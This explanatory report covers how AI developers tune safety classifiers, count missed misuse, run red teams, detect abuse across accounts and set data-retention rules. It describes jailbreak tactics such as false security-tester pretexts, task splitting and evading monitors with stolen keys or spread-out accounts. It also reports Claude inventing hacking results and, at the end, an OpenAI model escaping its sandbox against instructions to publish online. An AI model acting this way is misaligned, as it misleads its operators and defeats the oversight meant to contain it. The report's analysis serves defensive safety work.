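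### From logs to a new classifier

The developer begins by sampling sessions from its records, which is one reason Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models. Retention has a drawback for customers. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the market research firm Forrester, points out that the 30-day window lines up with a White House executive order on sharing frontier models with the government, so safety monitoring and possible government access are now closely linked. Axios reported that in September Anthropic introduced protections for business customers that it called equivalent to zero data retention, while still allowing it to police malicious use.

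Someone then has to decide whether the rules allow each sampled session. There are too many sessions for people to read, so developers have language models do much of this labeling. While preparing Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model judge whether each session was purely defensive. Anthropic then compared how many of the defensive sessions different models' classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. So traffic from weaker public models helped Anthropic measure false positives for a stronger one.

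The labels depend on rules about kinds of request, because a session seldom proves what the user intends. Intent is often hard to judge in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A grader can decide whether the rules cover a request for help with such work, but has little evidence of whether the person wants a medicine or a poison.

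Using the labels, the developer can estimate how often the classifier is wrong and on what subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier against chemical weapons that Anthropic's researchers added to a Claude model. The classifier raised refusals only slightly across all traffic, but more noticeably on chemistry questions.

A developer can respond to these errors by changing the threshold, which is the classifier score above which the system blocks an exchange, or by retraining the classifier. Raising the threshold is quick, but it lets through more harmful exchanges as well as more harmless ones. Retraining takes longer but can reduce both kinds of error at once if it works.

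Anthropic's retraining starts with the constitution, the classifier's written rules. In the chemical weapons example, permitted uses included listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, while restricted uses included acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found that spelling out the permitted uses was essential for keeping false positives down. Anthropic staff took the same approach in the weeks before the biology update of 7 August 2026, rewriting the rules to exempt harmless uses.

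Developers then have to turn the rules into training examples. In the 2025 method, a language model without the usual training to refuse wrote requests for each category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also had another model invent new attacks, and added ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors, not from customers. Under this method, traffic changes the classifier indirectly. For example, if staff notice in the logs that the classifier blocks questions about blood tests, they write a rule that permits such questions, and a model turns the rule into many training examples.

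Before a new version of a safeguard replaces the old one, a developer can run it silently on live traffic, where it records which requests it would block but blocks none. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic ran this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests. A silent run shows how many customers the new version would wrongly block before it blocks any. Because the old version handles the same requests, reviewers can concentrate on the ones where the two disagree. But attackers don't adapt to a classifier that never blocks them, so a silent run is weak evidence of how well it would resist them.

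For the August biology update, Anthropic said it had verified that the retrained classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research content while permitting more harmless uses. It then switched the classifier on for everyone, and did not describe a silent run beforehand.

### Refusal rates and red teams

The two research papers report more about both kinds of error than Anthropic's product announcements do. Each measures false positives on real traffic and tests robustness by red teaming, in which people are paid to attack the system. The red teamers tried to get answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight such questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

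| Classifier system | Share of production traffic refused | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | about 44% | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only (2025) | 0.38% more than without it | Over 95% of new attack attempts refused |
| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts |
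| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap first check, costlier second check | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version (January 2026) | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

About 183 people actively attacked the prototype, and none got it to answer all ten test questions even at half detail, but it refused 44% of traffic, which made it unusable for a chat service. The researchers then enlarged the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic with a constitution covering the same weapons as the prototype's. It also stopped more of the old attacks in a sample than the prototype had. This suggests the classifier had become better at telling harmless content from harmful, although the comparison favours the newer version because the red teamers had designed those attacks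 to beat the prototype.

The table gives reason to doubt that the new design caused all of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, the best-known comparison between the papers. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073%. They had set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection, so the refusal rate was partly their choice. The units also differ, since 0.38% is a share of conversations, which can each contain many requests, and 0.05% is a share of individual requests. Finally, the 0.38% comes from only 19 of the 5,000 conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled, so another sample could easily have given 0.2% or 0.6%.

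The attack results also need careful interpretation, because one, two and five vulnerabilities are too few to rank the last three systems, and the questions and payments changed during testing. Together those three systems had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design, which is somewhat better evidence of progress. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks for the two-check system, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

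Neither paper estimates from traffic what share of real harmful requests the classifier caught. There is a good arithmetical reason for that.

### Why misses are so expensive to count

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. (These numbers are invented, and a real developer wouldn't know the 1,000.)

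| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,940 | 9,899,060 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 100,940 flagged sessions, 950 are harmful, a precision of about 0.9%. Precision is this low even though the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless sessions, because there are almost 10,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

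This makes false positives quick to study. A reviewer who reads 1,000 flagged sessions will find around 991 harmless ones. At a minute each, that takes about 17 hours. The developer then knows there are roughly 100,000 false positives and has several hundred examples to sort by subject.

The 50 misses are among 9.9 million unflagged sessions, so a reviewer must read about 198,000 sessions to expect to find one. At the same speed, that takes 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Finding one miss would still tell the developer little about the recall. If the recall were 90%, there would be 100 misses, and the same amount of reading would turn up two on average, but chance could easily produce one or two in either case. To estimate the number of misses to within about a third, the developer would need to find roughly ten, which means reading about 2 million sessions.

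A language model can grade the sessions much faster than people can read them, but it also makes errors. Suppose it flags all 50 misses, along with 0.1% of the harmless sessions. People would then have to review 9,949 sessions, or about 200 for each miss instead of 198,000. This assumes that the grader recognises what the classifier missed, but a disguise that gets past one language model may well get past another. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of this on a small scale. Two separate language-model classifiers tended to give attacks similar scores, while the scores from a probe reading the main model's internal activations matched theirs less closely. A developer looking for misses should therefore prefer a grader that works differently from the classifier it is checking.

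Developers can also look for misses among sessions that one check flagged and another cleared, where they are more likely. In the final system of the 2026 paper, the first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which cleared nearly all of it. Anthropic similarly drew on traffic picked out by its monitoring probes for its tests of requests to find software flaws. But this approach won't find attacks that the first check failed to flag.

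These shortcuts are worth taking because each miss they uncover is something to fix. But they give only a minimum number of misses. To calculate recall, the developer would also need to know how many harmful sessions nobody found.

### What the 85% and 60% figures mean

Customers welcome a falling block rate, but it can have very different causes. Suppose a new version flags 15,141 of the same 10 million sessions, 85% fewer than before.

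The classifier may have become better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones. It might still catch 950 harmful sessions but flag only 14,191 harmless ones, with no increase in misses. Or the developer may have moved the boundary and accepted more risk. The classifier might now catch 800 harmful sessions and flag 14,341 harmless ones. Misses would have quadrupled from 50 to 200, but the block rate would be the same as in the first case. A reviewer reading unflagged sessions would have to detect that misses had risen from one in 200,000 sessions to one in 50,000.

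The developer may also have changed the policy to permit something it used to forbid. In that case the old blocks were correct under the old rules, and the fall in blocks doesn't measure accuracy. Blocks can also fall because the traffic changed, for example when a biologist whose requests were being blocked gives up on the model.

The 85% for biology came from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's diagram shows the classifier's boundary moving towards the dual-use region, which shrinks the safety margin, and the caption adds that the classifier has become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. The policy on dual-use research stayed largely the same. Some of the 85% is therefore probably a real improvement in the classifier, but it's unclear how much, because Anthropic didn't publish recall for the old and new versions alongside the 85%.

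The reduction also looks more impressive because the original safeguard was so broad. Fable 5 launched with almost all of biology blocked, and it is easy to make a large percentage cut in blocks that were never meant to be precise. The 2025 researchers similarly started with a prototype built for robustness, then cut refusals by 96%, from 44% to 1.74%.

In September, Axios reported, from Anthropic's posts about the Fable 5.1 release, that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. This is most likely the August figure repeated, because the system card says that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A second 85% cut would leave only about 2% of the original blocks. The wording had also changed from a result in Anthropic's tests to a forecast of what customers would experience.

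The cyber figure is harder to interpret because it measures interventions per session and, as Axios reported it, applies only to some users. A 60% drop doesn't necessarily mean that 60% fewer people run into a block. If a programmer's long session used to trigger five fallbacks and now triggers two, interventions have fallen by 60%, but the safeguards still interrupt the session.

Part of the drop came from the new permission to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which would have cut the block rate even if the classifier had not improved. According to the system card, Anthropic allowed this because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Anthropic kept blocking searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

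The test on defensive coding sessions is easier to interpret, because tasks such as patching a known flaw or writing secure code were supposed to pass under the old rules too. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them, so either the classifier had improved or its margin on such work had narrowed. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of recall on harmful cyber requests, meaning they reached the top of its scale. This is reassuring about obvious misuse, but the test uses prepared examples, not a sample of what attackers send. And because the classifiers already score at the top, the test can no longer show whether the next version is slightly worse.

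The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, but customers would have compared it with the version of Fable 5 they had been using more recently. By August, programmers had spent several weeks with the stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced after Amazon's report, which flagged harmless coding more often. Some of the relief they felt in September may have come from undoing that change.

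### Complaints come from one side only

Developers can learn about errors from customer complaints as well as from logs. Complaints are useful because they point to the blocks that hurt customers most. In the example above, if one in a hundred wrongly flagged users complains, the developer receives about 1,000 complaints from them and none from the 50 people who got harmful help.

Suppose the developer responds by loosening the safeguard, as in the version that catches only 800 harmful sessions. Complaints fall from 1,000 to about 143, and revenue may rise. No one reports the extra 150 harmful sessions it misses, so every number on the developer's dashboard improves. A developer that tunes its safeguards on feedback alone will therefore keep loosening them, without anyone deciding to accept more misuse.

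With Fable 5, a stream of complaints about false positives and Anthropic's own plan to reduce them both pushed toward looser safeguards. On launch day Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company already expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline as it continued testing after launch.

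The one well-documented tightening of Fable 5's safeguards began when Amazon's researchers looked for a bypass and reported what they found. Production traffic doesn't reveal a bypass like this unless somebody searches for it. Anthropic's programme for submitting cyber jailbreaks tries to make up for this by giving people who find one somewhere to report it.

### The safeguard nobody could see

Customers also won't complain about false positives if they can't tell that a safeguard has acted. Fable 5's original limits on building frontier AI models had this problem because they weakened its answers without customers being told.

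Goldman reported that the backlash began within hours of the launch and centred on a paragraph in the 319-page system card. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote of "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopoly. Without that paragraph, the people affected would have had little to complain about beyond occasional disappointing answers.

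Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback, with the API returning a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower and could ship quickly with "very few false positives".

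An attacker who sees a block knows that his last attempt failed, and he can reword it until one gets through. If the model instead gives a weak answer, he can't be sure whether a safeguard or the model's own limits caused it, so the developer can use a smaller safety margin. But a researcher with a harmless request can't tell either, and she may blame her own prompt or decide that the model isn't very good. The developer's claim of very few false positives then rests entirely on its own sampling and labelling, because customers don't know enough to contradict it.

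Anthropic told Goldman that making the safeguards visible might mean users saw more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but customers would be able to recognise and report these errors. Anthropic called its original choice the wrong trade-off, and it surely was the wrong one for learning from deployment.

### Attacking every new version

If customers can see blocks, attackers can too, and customer feedback won't show whether a looser classifier still resists attackers. A developer has to test this by attacking each new version before switching it on. The developer should use attacks that were not part of the training data, because the classifier may only have memorised those that were.

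Sharma and colleagues built a held-out set of 5,681 attack attempts using techniques absent from the process that varied their training data. The improved classifier system refused over 95% of them, while the model by itself refused 14%. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as an increase of no more than 0.5% on one set of ordinary conversations. This rule limits how often customers are wrongly refused, but it sets no minimum for the share of attacks caught. A developer more worried about misuse could instead set that minimum using held-out attacks, then look for the fewest false positives. The developer could then respond to complaints by improving the classifier, but not by letting it fall below the minimum.

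A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated as attackers invent new ones, so Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against attackers that adapt. Anthropic's automated attacker can try again after each block, much as a real attacker can when a safeguard is visible. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests on tasks that required reproducing known exploits, and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker sought answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and obtained useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

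These results make it less likely that Anthropic achieved its lower block rate by giving up much protection. They don't measure recall on real misuse, because nobody knows how closely the testers' attacks resemble those of criminals. Results can also depend heavily on who does the testing, since experts broke the two-check system in the 2026 paper after the bounty hunters had failed.

A policy change also complicates the comparison between versions. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic did not count one of them because the model had identified and patched a flaw, which the rules now permit. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that each complied with the rules. Gray Swan's attacker got the model to identify flaws in source code, which didn't count either. Scoring the same attacks under both the old and new rules would separate what the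 classifier now fails to catch from what the developer has decided to allow.

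## Which signs of misuse can a developer see, and which stay hidden?

Reading unflagged sessions at random turns up almost no misuse, so a developer needs leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's team of investigators, lists four sources of these leads: automated detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, partners who share intelligence, and public information. The investigators work out what someone was doing and, if they can, who it was. They then ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

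Developers get many leads too late to protect the first victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who used Claude to break into a software company and went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. An investigation that takes a week can end such a campaign and help catch the next one, but by then the criminals have already stolen that company's data.

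### Patterns across many requests

Misuse that looks harmless one request at a time may stand out when a developer examines all of an account's requests together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an automated monitor flags 2% of an ordinary programmer's requests as slightly suspicious and 10% of an attacker's. One flagged request is weak evidence of misuse. But over 200 requests, the programmer will average 4 flags and the attacker 20, and the programmer would almost never reach 20 by chance.

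Now suppose the attacker spreads his 200 requests evenly over 20 accounts. Each account has a 65% chance of having at least one request flagged, but an ordinary account that sends 10 requests has an 18% chance. On a service with a million such ordinary accounts, about 180,000 would wrongly look suspicious. The attacker could also buy access from a reseller who runs many customers through one account. If that account sends 20,000 requests, including his 200, the monitor will flag about 416, compared with 400 if every customer were innocent. That difference of 16 is smaller than the variation of about 20 that chance alone typically produces.

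The developer therefore has to link accounts that belong together and separate customers who share one. In one case, Anthropic found that an account was logging in through the same infrastructure as a group of accounts already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had taken about an hour to draft an entire grant application with Claude Opus 5 for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers had let it through because the research was explicitly about weakening the virus.

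Some misuse is visible only in the pattern across many conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as having only human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 real people. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to invented people.

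Very large campaigns are easier to notice, even when they are spread across thousands of accounts. Anthropic says that operators it linked to Alibaba tried to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to them between May and July 2026, from more than 3,500 accounts at the peak. An attacker who needs only a few hundred good answers leaves much less activity to detect.

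Misuse through stolen accounts is hard to detect because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. One activist hacker who targeted European political parties worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use the model. He mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. To catch him, a developer has to notice a change in a customer's usage, which requires a record of past usage.

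### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

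The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Checking requests one at a time reveals little in such a case, because a malicious request can look the same as a legitimate one. Anthropic wrote that the attack was eventually detected because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which is too fast for a human team to have typed them.

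Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, only that the disguise let the group "fly under the radar for long enough to launch their campaign". The ten days it mentions are how long it investigated after the detection, during which it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Without a start date, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic took hours or months to detect the campaign, which is what they would most need to know to judge how well its monitoring worked.

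In response to the attack, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and widened its detection to cover the new pattern. It also began prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks early and developing new methods for investigating large operations spread over many accounts. Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how much faster it would catch a similar campaign.

Besides helping with detection, the records showed that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results. A developer can learn from such transcripts how much the model added to the operators' abilities, which is hard to estimate from tests alone.

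By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone individuals. That could reflect more attackers, better detection or both. Counting cases can't show which explanation is right, and Anthropic says it chose the report's cases for being notable, not typical.

### Known groups and banned accounts

An investigation can also start with a group that someone has already identified. INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The operator used Claude to write pro-Russian stories for a local radio station, along with employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia. Much of this looked like an ordinary local journalist's work, so Anthropic needed outside knowledge of who the people were to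 recognize the operation.

Such investigations show in detail what a group wants and how it uses the model. Anthropic linked another set of accounts to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard and identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, many of them connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had independently published a report on one of the group's methods in July 2026, which gives outsiders some corroboration. But these investigations are slow, and they start from groups that somebody has already noticed.

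Developers can look for common features among the accounts they have caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that high-risk attackers get AI systems to coordinate more of an operation. Anthropic updated its classifiers and internal monitoring to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk group.

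This is a reasonable use of the data, but it covers only the 832 accounts that the developer's safeguards or investigators found. If some attackers escape detection because they behave quite differently, studying the banned accounts will make the developer better at catching the kind of attacker it already catches.

### Conversations in bulk

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) describes another Anthropic method, one that doesn't start from a suspect. A language model records what each conversation is about, and software groups similar conversations. A model then gives each group a title and a summary without personal details, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Analysts can browse the groups without reading anyone's conversation.

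When Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations with Claude, the most common uses were ordinary ones, such as developing websites and apps. Clio also exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for manipulating search engines, although none of the network's conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own.

Clio works best on misuse that many accounts commit in similar ways. It is poor at finding one person with an unusual request, partly because it protects privacy by discarding groups that contain too few people. A well-disguised request may also end up in a group with the harmless requests it resembles. How soon Clio reveals anything depends on how often someone runs it and reads the results.

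Bulk analysis can also start from who the users are. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. A developer looking only at the subject of each conversation would have had little reason to group these efforts.

### Outside reports and how to weigh them

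People outside the company can report misuse that is already happening, as in the tip about the radio station, or jailbreaks that could enable misuse. Jailbreak reports from bug bounties or from researchers like Amazon's may arrive within days of a launch or after a year. They cover only what the finders thought to try and chose to disclose, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that no jailbreaks exist.

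The developer then has to decide how urgent each report is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
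| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work remains once someone knows the technique | Much effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

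The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. CJS-0 is informational, and the others are low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if nobody can fix the problem soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

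If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. A jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021, but it gets CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

It makes sense to measure a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what people can already do with other models. But by this measure, a jailbreak can become less severe because competitors have released stronger models, even if the developer's own safeguards haven't improved. If a developer reports fewer severe jailbreaks each year, the decline may reflect competitors' releases as much as better safeguards.

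The score also depends on what the finder tried. A score based only on the easy examples in a report like Amazon's would be far too low if the technique also worked on harder targets, so the developer should test how much a reported technique can do before scoring it.

Discoverability is harder to score than the table suggests. A trusted finder can keep a technique secret, but can't stop someone else from discovering it. It is also hard to know which finders to trust. In Anthropic's September report, one attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into and extorted.

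### Applications for trusted access

People can apply for trusted access before they have done anything risky with the model, whereas the other signals come from people using or testing it. A developer that runs a programme such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program learns from applications which professionals its blocks are hindering. The applications also give it an organisation to check and a stated purpose to compare with later use.

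They reveal much less about attackers, who can choose not to apply. Credentials don't establish a user's intent either. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher who had spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu viruses that adapt to mammals. The researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, but came from a region where the company doesn't offer its models and had hidden that fact. Understanding such viruses could help someone detect a coming pandemic or start one.

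Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. A developer that relaxes safeguards for a vetted user still needs to watch for changes in that user's behaviour, because others may try to steal the user's access.

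### What no signal reaches

Anthropic faced several blind spots at once in May 2026, when its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that might make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can support vaccines as well as weapons. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated anyway because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

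It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform hid where its traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention, so the content was not available for Anthropic to examine later. Its developers also built a way to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. (It does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.)

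Under zero data retention, the classifier could still check each request as it arrived, but Anthropic could not go back and compare requests. Anthropic seems to have learned as much as it did partly because the platform's developers had also used Claude outside the zero-retention service to help build their product, leaving more evidence than a more careful operator would have.

When people divide a task among several developers' models, each developer sees only its own part. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to human workers, and a third model for pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies, which helps once a developer has noticed the misuse, but no developer has a reason to share if none of the parts looks suspicious.

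Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is even harder to detect. A person who runs one on a private computer leaves no logs with any developer. If Claude refuses someone's harmful request and they turn to such a model, Anthropic sees the refusal but not what they do next. A fall in harmful requests to Claude may therefore mean that people gave up or that they switched to another model.

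Harm can also occur where no AI company can see it. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the material is in circulation, and then relies on public research and other companies' data. The effects can also take a long time to appear. A pro-government operator in Kenya used Claude to prepare fake grassroots posts for the 2027 general election, so nobody could know in 2026 what effect they would have.

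In biology, even the user may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A developer reading those researchers' conversations with a model would have seen no intent to build weapons.

In the cases described in its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or other Mythos-class models apart from one distillation campaign. Safeguards are probably part of the reason. The bird flu researcher, for example, used only two of Anthropic's weaker models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block that kind of work. But the finding is limited evidence that misuse is rare. Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two months of the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026, and any misuse that the signals missed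 would not appear in the report.

### The 30-day rule

Anthropic required Mythos-class traffic to be kept for 30 days because some patterns of misuse can't be seen in a single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works.

The rule applied on every platform that offered Fable 5. Anthropic already kept ordinary consumers' conversations, so in practice the change affected organisations with zero data retention. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

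Thirty days of records would cover much of the activist hacker's campaign, but not all of a campaign that lasts from May to July. A patient attacker can wait for the records of his early steps to expire before he starts the later ones, as long as nothing he does looks suspicious enough for the developer to keep them longer.

Businesses objected to monitoring mostly over contracts and confidentiality, not over whether it works. Forrester pointed out that using a Mythos-class model voided a company's negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies would have had to rewrite contracts and tell their own customers that another firm held their data. Many also work under strict rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their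 own staff to do any human review.

Anthropic had written that its data retention policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and might hurt its business if competitors didn't follow, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors didn't follow, and in August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as a way to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and outputs. OpenAI is also testing a system that would hide customers' data from the company even while its models process it.

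### Letting customers hold the records

In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. The traffic must still be stored for 30 days, but a business can keep it in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, periodically scans the stored data for signs of serious misuse. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the exchange and decides what to do. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the related data.

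Anthropic released an early version on 23 November 2026, which *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described as a public beta. In the meantime, some organisations can use the public Fable models with no data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as a temporary arrangement for eligible customers' internal business applications, which Anthropic may withdraw in response to misuse. The table compares the three arrangements, assuming that a customer of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards turns on all the privacy options.

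| | 30-day rule | Temporary zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the stored traffic | Anthropic or a cloud platform | Nobody stores it | The customer |
| Classifiers check requests as they arrive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated search for patterns in stored traffic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can read a flagged exchange | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Nobody, since no record remains | The customer's own staff |

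Late in the year, some companies' use of a Mythos-class model left no record that anyone could search for patterns, while the default rule still applied to everyone else. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to accept this, and the companies it chose may well be unlikely to attack anybody. But criminals steal companies' keys, and a thief using an exempt company's key would leave no searchable record either.

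Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should help when a customer's key is stolen. A bank that receives an alert about its own key has a strong reason to act, and it knows better than Anthropic which activity is normal for its staff. The design works less well when the misuse comes from the customer's side. If a reseller's clients were misusing the model, the reseller would receive the alert, and Anthropic would know that something had happened but could not read the activity itself.

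Combining evidence from several companies may also become harder. If a group uses keys stolen from ten businesses, each business may hold a tenth of the campaign in its own cloud, which may not look suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Anthropic also wanted retained traffic so that it could find new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. If a customer's staff decide that a flagged exchange was harmless, or discover a new attack, Anthropic can use this to improve its classifiers only if they report it.

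## What does limited use reveal about the model's own behaviour?

A restricted release can reveal much more about a model's own behaviour than about misuse. Misuse begins with a person who wants to do harm, but a model can also behave badly while an honest person is using it for ordinary tasks, for example by ignoring an instruction or claiming to have done work it hasn't done. Developers call such behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departs from what they and the user intended.

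### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then misbehaved in ways that its existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

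The new model differed from earlier models mainly in being more persistent. OpenAI runs its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can affect outside it. When earlier models reached those limits, they stopped and went back to the user, but the new model often kept trying.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public competition to find faster ways to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model instead followed the competition's instructions, which were to submit entries on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and then published its training method. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. One of them was Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing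 on the same task.

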